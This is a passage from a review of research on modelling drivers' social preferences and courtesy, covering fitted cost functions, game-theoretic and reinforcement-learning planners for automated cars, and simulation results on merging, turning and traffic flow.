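Markkula and colleagues next compared their models with 7,200 trials in which 60 people in virtual reality decided when to cross. People tended to cross either early, before the next car arrived, or late, when a yielding car had nearly stopped. Only models with two further mechanisms predicted both the early and the late crossings. One mechanism combines noisy observations over time to estimate where the car is, and the other delays a decision until one option has looked better for long enough.

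The simplest model with all these parts also predicted how timing and zebra markings changed who went first in 1,280 encounters between 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians. These numbers and the design match those of the experiment by Kalantari and colleagues, in which SVO scores did not predict who went first. Markkula and colleagues didn't fit the model to either set of trials, so its successful predictions are stronger evidence than a good fit would be.

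Real drivers who don't yield speed up considerably more than the model does. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that drivers may also want to shorten the pedestrian's wait, and that adding social value orientation (SVO) could account for this. They also didn't add a social weight to the simpler models, so concern for the pedestrian might replace some of the components that the full model adds.

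A queue of traffic just beyond the crossing could help to separate the two explanations. If the queue would hold the driver up anyway, a selfish driver gains nothing by getting the pedestrian across sooner and has no reason to brake hard, while a driver who wants to spare the pedestrian a wait has as much reason to brake hard as before.

### Other features that improve the fit

In the courtesy test on NGSIM, adding a feature for the following driver's inconvenience made planned lane changes more like the recorded ones. Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig (2023) repeated the design in *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, using the unpredictability of nearby cars as the added feature instead, and the fit also improved.

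The researchers measured a car's unpredictability by how badly an existing neural network had predicted its position over the previous 0.2 seconds. Their baseline model had five features: distance to the target lane, deviation from the speed of traffic, turning rate, and closeness in time to the cars in front and behind. The second model added two versions of the closeness features that treat an unpredictable car as if it were nearer. They fitted both models by maximum-entropy IRL, again with the Laplace approximation, and tested them on 163 held-out lane changes.

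Adding the unpredictability feature reduced the model's average distance from the recorded paths by 1–4% in the three data sets from Interstate 80, 8–14% in the three from US Highway 101 and 6% in highD, for a weighted average of 5.9%. The reductions ranged from about 5 to 85 centimetres. In one recorded lane change, the car behind in the target lane accelerated just as the driver began to move over. The driver held back, and so did the model with the unpredictability feature, while the baseline model cut in.

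An observer could describe the same hesitation as courtesy, since cutting in would have made the other car brake. Samavi and colleagues acknowledge that adding any feature sufficiently different from the baseline's might improve the fit. Courtesy and unpredictability both give a driver a reason to leave more room for the car behind, so either feature could account for behavior caused by the other. A car may also seem unpredictable because NGSIM recorded its position badly.

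Fitting four models to the same lane changes would compare the features directly: one model with neither feature, two with one feature each, and one with both. Suppose either feature alone cuts the average error from 4.0 to 3.8 metres. If using both also gives 3.8, they contain the same information, and the test can't show which one matters to drivers. If using both cuts the error to 3.6, each feature adds information the other lacks.

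Yielding may also be a form of communication. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds rewards for showing one's own intentions and for finding out the other driver's. On NGSIM, these rewards reduced the prediction error for necessary lane changes by up to 20% compared with a model without them. In one case, a driver slowed down early before moving in front of another car. Under the model, the driver did this to find out whether the other driver would yield.

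However, the researchers divided each encounter of about 15 seconds into 50 three-second scenes, using 35 for fitting and 15 for testing. The scenes must overlap, so the model was tested on encounters it had already been partly fitted to. The model also penalises making other cars brake and rewards benefiting the other driver. The results therefore show that a third kind of feature can improve predictions, but not that communication can replace concern for others.

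### Aggressive cut-ins

Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, modelled cutting into a small gap as a game between two self-interested drivers who make mistakes. One decides whether to cut in, and the other decides whether to yield. If drivers put much weight on each other's interests, such cut-ins should be hard to explain without a social term.

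The scenes came from highD. In each, a driver was travelling at a different speed from a car in the next lane and had a gap of 1 to 4.5 seconds in front of that car. Drivers cut in 21.5% of the time. Song compared utilities learned from the recordings with a benchmark of preset utilities based on acceleration and the braking needed to avoid a crash.

| Model | Correct predictions overall | Share of predicted cut-ins that happened (precision) | Share of actual cut-ins predicted (recall) |
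|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with preset utilities | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% |
| Learned, most precise version | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% |
| Learned, with recent history | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% |

The highest precision, 51.0%, is well above the 21.5% expected from random guessing. But always predicting that the driver would stay in lane would have been right 78.5% of the time, more often than any of the models. Song accepted this lower accuracy to make the models sensitive to cut-ins, which are rarer and more dangerous.

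The contrast with the benchmark is less reliable. If 21.5% of cases are cut-ins and a model detects 39% of them, its precision can't fall below about 10%, even if it wrongly flags every case that isn't a cut-in. The 4.4% figure must come from a different mix of cases or contain an error.

The results also provide little evidence about strategy. In the learned models, cutting in has the same utility whether or not the other driver yields, so the decision depends on a weighted score of the traffic situation and not on the other driver's response. Song interprets one of the learned weights as a strong aversion to cutting in front of a faster car, which could come from fear or consideration.

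No version includes a separate social term. The closest is a hybrid model that can use the braking forced on the other car, but its reported precision of only 5.3% is again too low to be consistent with its recall and the share of cut-ins. It also differs from the better models in many other ways. The study therefore shows that self-interested utilities can identify some aggressive manoeuvres, but not whether adding a social weight would identify more.

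### Caution, returned favours and right of way

A driver who dislikes uncertainty may yield more often than the average cost of going first would suggest. Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, represent this by replacing the average cost with

$$J = \frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big],$$

where $C$ is the uncertain cost and $\theta$, here, is the driver's sensitivity to risk. A positive $\theta$ gives bad outcomes extra weight, a negative one makes the driver risk-seeking, and as $\theta$ approaches zero $J$ becomes the ordinary average.

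Suppose going first has a 10% chance of costing Ana 10 and otherwise costs her nothing, while waiting always costs her 2. Going first costs 1 on average, so a risk-neutral driver would go. With $\theta = 0.5$, the risk-adjusted cost of going is about 5.5, so Ana waits. She waits whenever $\theta$ is above about 0.15. If going first also costs Ben 2, a researcher who ignored Ana's caution could explain her wait only by giving her a social weight above 0.5.

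In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, risk-averse drivers yielded more often and kept a greater distance. When the researchers showed 27 people one aggressive and one conservative trajectory from their planner, 26 correctly identified the aggressive one. Attitudes to risk are therefore enough to create driving styles that people recognise, although the study doesn't measure how much yielding on real roads comes from caution.

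Expected reciprocity is another selfish reason to yield. If giving way lowers Ana's utility by 1 and someone giving way to her raises it by 3, yielding benefits her on average when it has more than a one in three chance of earning her a favour that she wouldn't otherwise get. Strangers on a highway rarely meet again, so reciprocity should matter little there, but it could matter a good deal among neighbours on a narrow street.

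It could also matter in the coupled simulator, where each participant knowingly merged with the same partner 110 times. Siebinga and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have learned each other's habits. Their data are public, so anyone could check whether drivers who had just gone first were more likely to yield the next time neither car had an advantage. That would suggest turn-taking, though people also take turns because they think it is fair.

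Drivers can also yield because they are following a right-of-way rule, without being cautious or expecting the favour to be returned. Such a rule can select one of the two equilibria in Ana and Ben's merge, and neither driver has to care about the other to follow it. In the experiment by Kalantari and colleagues, zebra markings affected who went first far more than SVO did.

Rules also affect drivers' behavior in the models without a social weight. Siebinga and colleagues let customs shift a driver's risk threshold, and Markkula and colleagues penalize drivers for ignoring a pedestrian's priority. These drivers don't care how the other person fares, but they aren't purely selfish if the penalty for breaking a rule represents conscience rather than fear of a crash or a fine.

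### Telling these explanations apart from concern for others

Some of these mechanisms may be how a social preference works in practice. In the second before a merge, a driver can't calculate how it will affect everyone, so someone who cares about other people might follow customs, watch for signs of confusion and act early when a situation looks risky. Ana's threshold may be low partly because she doesn't want to hurt Ben. Some economists also model returning favours as a social preference.

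This reply makes sense for customs and habits, which people may have adopted out of consideration. It is less convincing for the driver who brakes hard to get a pedestrian out of the way, because self-interest explains every step. In either case, a mechanism that serves a social preference should respond, at least over time, to how much the other person stands to gain or lose. If it never does, calling it concern for others does not improve the prediction.

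Researchers could test each rival by changing the circumstance it depends on while keeping the other person's costs the same:

| Rival explanation | What to change | If the rival is the whole explanation | If concern for others is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Make the other car's behaviour less variable, with the same average | The driver yields less | Little change |
| Hurrying the other along | Block the road beyond the crossing | The driver stops braking early | Little change |
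| Reciprocity | Pair people who will never meet again | The driver yields less | Little change |
| Right-of-way rules | Change the markings but not the delays | The driver follows the markings | The driver follows the delays |

A more direct test would change only the other person's stakes. In a driving simulator, a computer could make the second car move the same way in every trial. A real person, whom the driver will never meet, would lose money for each second this car is delayed. The loss would be small in some trials and large in others, and the driver would know which. Position, speed, risk and right of way would stay the same, so a driver who yielded more when the loss was large would be responding to what happens to the other person. The driver might still be trying to please the experimenters, who could reduce this problem by keeping individual choices anonymous. None of the experiments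 in this section varied the other person's stakes in this way.

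## Using learned social terms to imitate people and plan a car's behaviour

A designer can decide how considerate a car should be without first working out why people yield. The designer can make the car imitate people by having it minimise a cost function whose terms, including the social weight, are fitted to recorded driving. Alternatively, the designer can use recordings only to learn what bothers other people, and choose the car's social weight separately.

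Sun and colleagues warn that a cost function learned from people is not necessarily one a car should pursue, and this applies to imitation. Recorded drivers let others in, but they also tailgate and shut others out, and a model that fits their driving well reproduces all of this. However, people can more easily anticipate a car that drives as they do. *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) defines socially compliant driving as behaving predictably and meeting other road users' expectations, including local customs and informal rules. A car can meet this definition without being considerate. Where drivers routinely close gaps to keep others out, a car that opens one may surprise the driver behind.

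Zhao and colleagues describe a similar split among designers. Some want automated cars to always cooperate with human drivers, while others want the cars to drive like people and hold an equal position on the road.

### Copying the way people turn left

In the Shanghai recordings, drivers turning left in front of oncoming traffic looked competitive mainly when they had time to spare. Zhao and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule for an automated car. The car takes a competitive IPV of −22.5° if it estimates the oncoming driver's IPV at more than 22.5°, or if it has a time advantage of more than three seconds. Otherwise it takes a cooperative IPV of 45°.

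This is only partly imitation. The competitive setting is close to the recorded average for competitive turns, but 45° matches only the most cooperative driver in the data and is far above the average for turning drivers. The evidence for the three-second threshold is limited, because the difference in head start between competitive and cooperative turns was only borderline statistically significant.

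A car that copies the competitive IPV of −22.5° is rewarded for passing closer to the oncoming vehicle, because the group reward grows with the distance between the cars and has a weight of −0.38. But a person who turns briskly probably wants to save time or make it clear that they are going. A designer could get the same brisk turn by raising the weight on progress while keeping the weight on distance positive.

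Zhao and colleagues tested the rule in simulation with five oncoming cars, whose IPVs ranged from competitive to cooperative. Their planner, which predicts how the other driver will respond to each of its plans, turned in front of the fourth car, whose driver was slightly cooperative. A game-based planner that treated everyone as selfish turned at the same point but nearly forced that car to stop. A selfish planner that treated the other cars as moving obstacles waited for all five to pass.

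In a second test, the oncoming traffic never ended, and the cars started 10 to 15 metres apart with IPVs drawn from the recordings. The planner with the rule turned in front of highly cooperative drivers more often than the other planners did. But a planner with the same rule and no model of interaction squeezed into narrow gaps and sometimes crashed. It predicted the oncoming driver's path assuming its own car would hold its speed and steering, and then changed both.

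People can turn assertively because they watch for the other driver's response and can abandon the turn. A car that copies their assertiveness also has to watch for that response and be able to abandon the turn. Even the successful planner faced an easier task than a real car would, because the simulated drivers followed the same IPV model that the planner used to interpret their behaviour.

Large language models offer a way to imitate drivers without a cost function. In *Are base Large Language Models good human driver models?*, Mooi (2026) had OpenAI's o3 choose a car's speed in the symmetrical merge that Siebinga and colleagues had studied with people. The model yielded about equally often from either side when neither car had an advantage, and more often when the other car was ahead. But it left an average gap of 9.18 metres, compared with 3.85 metres in the human data, and relied on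 distance, whereas people relied heavily on relative speed. With the same prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro collided in 25.5% of merges, while o3 never did. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Judged by the size of the gap, o3 would seem far more courteous than people, but its prompt and its arithmetic could account for the difference.

### Choosing the weight in a planner

A designer who sets the social weight by hand can add it to a planner that already minimises a cost. Ozkan and Ma (2021), in *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic*, did this for a car following another vehicle, with a human driver behind. At every time step, the planner minimises

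$$\cos\varphi \sum_k (d^*_k - d_k)^2 \;+\; \sin\varphi \sum_k (v_{\text{limit}} - v_{H,k})^2$$

over a short horizon of steps $k$. Here $d_k$ is the car's distance to the vehicle in front, $d^*_k$ is the distance it would like, and $v_{H,k}$ is the speed of the human driver behind. The planner computes that driver's best response to each plan, using a cost function learned by IRL from demonstrations in a driving simulator. So the human's costs come from data, while the designer chooses $\varphi$.

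In a simulated commute, raising $\varphi$ from 0° to 45° cut the modelled human's average distance to the car from 31.6 to 15.3 metres, and the time gap from 2.17 to 1.08 seconds. Ozkan and Ma count this as a benefit because the same road can then carry more traffic, but it also halves the time the driver behind has to react. The simulated driver follows more closely because the courtesy term rewards the car for letting it drive near the speed limit, regardless of the gap. Ozkan and Ma suggest that people may follow more closely because they trust a considerate car, but the simulation doesn't model trust.

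### A merging car trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a car learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards, so the social weight goes into the reward before training begins. In *RACE-SM*, Poots (2024) trained cars this way to join a two-lane highway. The ramp leads into a 200-metre merging lane, and the car can move over at any point along it. The car enters the ramp at 13 metres per second, while highway traffic has a target speed of about 26. Ten times a second, the car chooses an acceleration or starts to change lanes.

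The reward is zero before the merging lane and −20 for a crash. Otherwise it is

$$\cos\varphi\; U_{\text{own}} + \sin\varphi\; U_{\text{others}},$$

with

$$\begin{aligned}
U_{\text{own}} &= \tfrac{1}{13}\,v + \tfrac{4}{13}\min(v_{\text{front}} - v,\; 0),\\
U_{\text{others}} &= \tfrac{15}{389}\,G - \tfrac{6}{13}\,D + \tfrac{8}{13}\min(v - v_{\text{behind}},\; 0).
\end{aligned}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, and $v_{\text{front}}$ and $v_{\text{behind}}$ are the speeds of the vehicles ahead of and behind the gap. $G$ is the size of the gap, and $D$ is the car's distance from its centre. $D$ is ignored when the car has more than 40 metres free both in front and behind. The car gains by driving fast but loses by closing in on the vehicle ahead. The others gain from a large gap with the car in the middle, and lose if the car is slower than the vehicle behind it.

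Suppose Ana's car can pull into a 30-metre gap, 5 metres off centre, at 26 metres per second, the same speed as the vehicles in front and behind. Or it can drop back to the middle of a 60-metre gap at 22 metres per second, with the vehicle in front travelling at 26 and the one behind at 24. With distances in metres and times in seconds, the small gap gives a utility of 2.00 for Ana's car and −1.15 for the others, and the large gap gives 1.69 for Ana's car and 1.08 for the others. The car takes the small gap if $\varphi$ is below about 8° and the large one if it is above.

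Poots didn't learn any of these numbers from drivers. The formula reflects what a designer thinks other people want, and $\varphi$ sets how much weight the car gives to those wants. Each car trained for 15 million time steps and then made 100 test merges in medium traffic, where a quarter of the drivers in the right lane were uncooperative.

| Share of merges, in % | $\varphi = 0°$ | $\varphi = 45°$ | $\varphi = 90°$ |
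|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict (somebody brakes hard) | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| On course to hit the vehicle in front within 10 seconds | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Vehicle behind on course to hit the car within 10 seconds | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor position in the gap | 19 | 6 | 36 |

The average merging speed was 21.4 metres per second for the selfish car, 24.1 at 45° and 24.7 at 90°. The selfish car probably merged slowly because closing in on the vehicle ahead reduced its reward, while holding up the vehicle behind did not.

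The fully altruistic car had the opposite problem. It ran up behind other vehicles and had to brake, because the penalty for closing in on the vehicle ahead belongs to $U_{\text{own}}$, which has a weight of zero at 90°. In four of its seven conflicts, it was the one that braked hard. The driver ahead also has an interest in not being hit, but the formula includes the penalty only in the car's own utility. Including it in both utilities might remove much of the apparent harm from full altruism.

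It is less clear why the altruistic car so often took a poor position in the gap, since its reward penalised that. It may have taken a bad position in exchange for a larger gap, or training may have settled on a poor solution.

The results favour 45°, but not conclusively. If the selfish and the 45° cars were equally prone to conflict, a difference at least as large as nine against two would arise by chance about 6% of the time. For two against seven, the figure is about 17%. Poots also tested the 45° car in lighter and heavier traffic. It had no collisions in either, and it had conflicts in 2% of merges in the lighter traffic and 5% in the heavier. Even the heaviest test traffic had fewer vehicles per hour than the car's training traffic.

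Nor would 45° necessarily be the best angle in a model that scaled the two utilities differently.

### Altruism levels that nobody demonstrated

If a model separates what people want for themselves from how much they care about others, a designer can keep the wants and change the caring. Villin and Dimitrakakis did this with their three simulated chefs, who were all selfish or slightly spiteful. After estimating each chef's intrinsic reward, they replaced one chef in a pair with a computer-controlled partner that maximised

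$$\hat r_1 + \lambda\, \hat r_2,$$

where $\hat r_1$ is the estimated reward of the chef it replaced, $\hat r_2$ is that of the remaining chef, and $\lambda$ is an altruism level set by the researchers. The remaining chef pursued only their own true reward. For a range of levels, the researchers compared this partner with an ideal one that knew both true rewards.

| How the partner learned | Error in the partner's behaviour | Error in the remaining chef's outcome |
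|---|---|---|
| Behaviour first, then rewards, from all three pairs of chefs | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| The same method, from one pair | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| An existing IRL method, from one pair | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copying recorded behaviour directly | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With recordings of all three pairs, the partner behaved almost like the ideal one across the whole range of altruism, including levels that none of the chefs had shown. Direct copying can't do this, because it has no altruism level to change.

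The existing method failed in a more worrying way. As the researchers raised its partner's intended altruism, the remaining chef did no better, and sometimes did worse. The method estimated the chefs' altruism about as well as the researchers' own method did with only one pair to learn from. But its estimates of what the chefs wanted were worse, and the partner used those estimates to decide how to help.

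The same thing could happen on the road. Suppose Ben would like a gap of 20 metres, so that his true cost is $\tfrac12(x-20)^2$, but he speeds up to shut people out because he hates to see a stranger get ahead. A model that mistakes this spite for a preference might conclude that he likes gaps of 5 metres. If Ana's automated car would choose 10 metres for itself, its total cost is

$$\tfrac12(x-10)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(x-5)^2.$$

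Increasing the car's social weight makes Ben worse off. With a weight of zero, the car leaves 10 metres and Ben's true cost is 50. With a weight of 1, it leaves 7.5 metres and his cost rises to 78. With a weight of 3, it leaves 6.25 metres and his cost is about 95.

A model fitted to traffic recordings is prone to this error because the recordings rarely show the same driver interacting with enough different people to separate the two motives. Raising the social weight in such a model may therefore not make a car drive more courteously. Writing other people's cost functions by hand, as Poots did, avoids copying their spite, but the car's behaviour then depends on the designer's guess about what they want.

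### Courtesy to several people at once

Most of the formulas in this field have one other driver. On a real road, helping one person often delays another, as in the simulation where a car backed up to block a third vehicle for the sake of an oncoming driver. Buckman, Karaman and Rus (2023), in *Studying the Impact of Semi-Cooperative Drivers on Overall Highway Flow*, extend SVO to many drivers by adding up pairs:

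$$V_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big(\cos\theta_{ij}\, R_i + \sin\theta_{ij}\, R_j\big),$$

where $R_i$ is driver $i$'s own reward and $\theta_{ij}$ is that driver's SVO towards driver $j$. Separate angles would allow a car to give an ambulance more weight than a delivery van, though in their tests each driver used the same angle for everyone.

The driver's own reward is counted once for every neighbour, so with $n$ neighbours and a single angle $\theta$, the social weight on each neighbour is roughly $\tan\theta / n$. A prosocial driver at 45° gives the others' average reward as much weight as their own, so each neighbour counts for less as the number of neighbours grows.

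Suppose Ana's automated car can stop to let Ben out of a side road. Stopping saves Ben 5 seconds but delays the car and each of the three drivers queuing behind it by 1 second. All the social weights in the table are 1 before any averaging.

| Whom the formula counts | Net benefit to others if the car stops | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Ben only | 5 seconds | Stops |
| The total for Ben and the three drivers behind | 2 seconds | Stops |
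| The average for Ben and the three drivers behind | 0.5 seconds | Drives on |
| Courtesy term for all four, unchanged-course baseline | −3 seconds | Drives on |

In the last row, Ben's gain is given no weight because he would have had to wait anyway, whereas stopping would newly delay the queue. With two more drivers in the queue, the formula that uses the total would also make the car drive on. A car that counted only Ben would stop however long the queue was.

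Using the total gives everyone's time equal weight, which is attractive for a public road. But in heavy traffic, the interests of a dozen nearby drivers could outweigh those of the car's own passenger, and the car might hardly ever merge. Averaging prevents this, but it makes the car less considerate to each person when the most people are affected. Either way, the designer also has to decide how far back in the traffic to count delays, since a delay can spread well beyond the vehicles the car can detect.

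### Who gains from considerate cars

Buckman and colleagues simulated 24 cars on a highway to see whether considerate drivers improve traffic as a whole. The drivers' preferred speeds ranged from 11.2 to 13.4 metres per second, so faster cars often came up behind slower ones. In each of ten starting arrangements, the researchers made 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the drivers prosocial and left the rest selfish. They then compared each car's average speed with its speed when everyone was selfish.

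More prosocial drivers did not significantly change the overall speed. Considerate drivers changed lanes or slowed down to let others pass, and the losses of some cars offset the gains of others. In a smaller test with eight cars and twice the traffic density, cooperation made traffic slower, perhaps because there was no room to use the gaps that drivers opened.

However, the gains were uneven, as drivers who stayed selfish went faster when more of the others became prosocial, while those who stayed prosocial saw little change. This creates a problem if each manufacturer sets the social weight of its own cars. A company could offer quicker trips by making its cars less considerate than the rest, but the advantage would disappear if every company did so. The result may not hold everywhere, since a social term also shortened the automated cars' own trips in Psarou and colleagues' simulations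 of route choice.

Ozkan and Ma found that their considerate car had a small effect on the vehicles behind it. They ran the vehicle in front at the recorded speeds of five NGSIM vehicles, one at a time. Setting the considerate car to 45° instead of 0° reduced the average distance between vehicles by about 4 to 6% and the average time gap by 4 to 8%. These changes are much smaller than those in the simulated commute, and the results don't show whether anyone arrived sooner.

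Unlike people, all the drivers in these simulations kept the same preferences throughout, however others treated them. Buckman and colleagues' drivers also knew each other's SVO, which real drivers do not.

### How people might treat a considerate car

Researchers fit most social weights to recordings of people driving among other people. A driver may care less about delaying an automated car, especially an empty one. In the earlier example, where Ana's car needed 6 metres more room, Ben fell back by $6\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ metres. If his social weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 towards people but only 0.1 towards automated cars, a planner based on human recordings would predict that he falls back 2 metres for an automated car, when he would actually fall back about half a metre.

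People might also take advantage of a car they know is considerate. Zhao and colleagues mention a concern that drivers will gradually learn to bully automated cars that always cooperate. Sagheb and colleagues' experiment makes this plausible, since people who repeatedly met an automated car found ways to resist its influence. But that car was meant to slow them down or make them yield, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat one meant to help them.

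The courtesy term may encourage pushiness. If Ben approaches faster than usual, he would have to brake harder for Ana's car, so the term penalises pulling in front of him more heavily. The car is then more likely to wait, which rewards him for approaching fast. A designer could limit this by measuring his inconvenience from a normal speed for the road instead of his chosen speed, or by letting the car insist on its right of way when he has plenty of time to react.

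Researchers could measure how differently people treat human and computer drivers by having them merge repeatedly with a car that makes the same programmed movements in every trial, telling some that a person is driving and others that a computer is. If people yielded less to the "computer" from the start, they would care less about it or expect it to be more patient. If the difference appeared only after many encounters, they would more likely have learned to exploit it.

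### Whether realistic simulated people train a better car

A car that learns by trial and error needs simulated people to practise with. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (October 2026) tested whether the most realistic ones are the best choice, both for highway driving and for a simulated robot hand taking an object from a person.

For the highway, the researchers built eight kinds of simulated driver. Three used MOBIL to change lanes but had different rules for following the car ahead. Three were neural networks trained on the highD recordings, and two accelerated and steered at random. The researchers trained a separate car with each kind of driver for 40,000 steps and repeated the training three times. They then tested every car with all eight kinds of driver, refitting those based on data to recordings they had set aside. The handover task had a similar design, with six models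 of the person handing over the object.

The researchers scored each human model on several common measures of realism and variety. For each measure, they asked how good a robot would result from choosing the model with the best score:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best robot's reward} - \text{chosen robot's reward}}{\text{best robot's reward} - \text{worst robot's reward}}.$$

A regret of 0 means that the measure picked the best training partner, and 1 means that it picked the worst. Of the three example measures, the first two compare trajectories after a neural network has condensed them into a few numbers. The ranges cover different versions of that network.

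| Measure of realism | Regret, highway | Regret, handover |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the distributions of real and simulated trajectories | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 |
| How densely simulated trajectories cluster near real ones | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Average difference in features such as speed and acceleration | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Selecting by the last measure gave the best partner for the highway task and the worst for the handover. No measure was reliable across both tasks and all trajectory representations, so a designer couldn't know in advance which one to trust.

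How closely the simulated drivers resembled real ones also didn't predict how well they trained a car. The MOBIL drivers looked most like real ones and almost never crashed, while the neural-network drivers crashed in 45 to 63% of runs. Yet cars trained with the neural-network drivers coped fairly well with the MOBIL drivers, while cars trained with the MOBIL drivers struggled with the neural-network ones. Training with the same kind of driver as in the test didn't guarantee the best result either. In tests with drivers that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a car trained with them earned an average reward of 26.9, less than cars trained with five of the other kinds. Training with difficult drivers may teach a car to handle trouble, but only up to a point, since cars trained with the random drivers did badly.

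The overall scores partly reflect the choice of test drivers. Five of the eight kinds crashed often or moved at random, so a car did well on average if it could handle traffic unlike that on any real road. The comparison on Intelligent Driver Model traffic avoids this problem, but all the tests used simulated drivers, not people.

The study implies that a social term that improves a model's fit to recorded driving doesn't necessarily help to train a car. The study can't isolate the effect of politeness, because its eight kinds of driver differed in too many ways. A direct test would train the same car twice with MOBIL drivers, once with a politeness factor of zero and once with 0.5, and then have both versions merge with real people in a driving simulator. A car trained only with polite drivers might rely on gaps that real drivers don't open.
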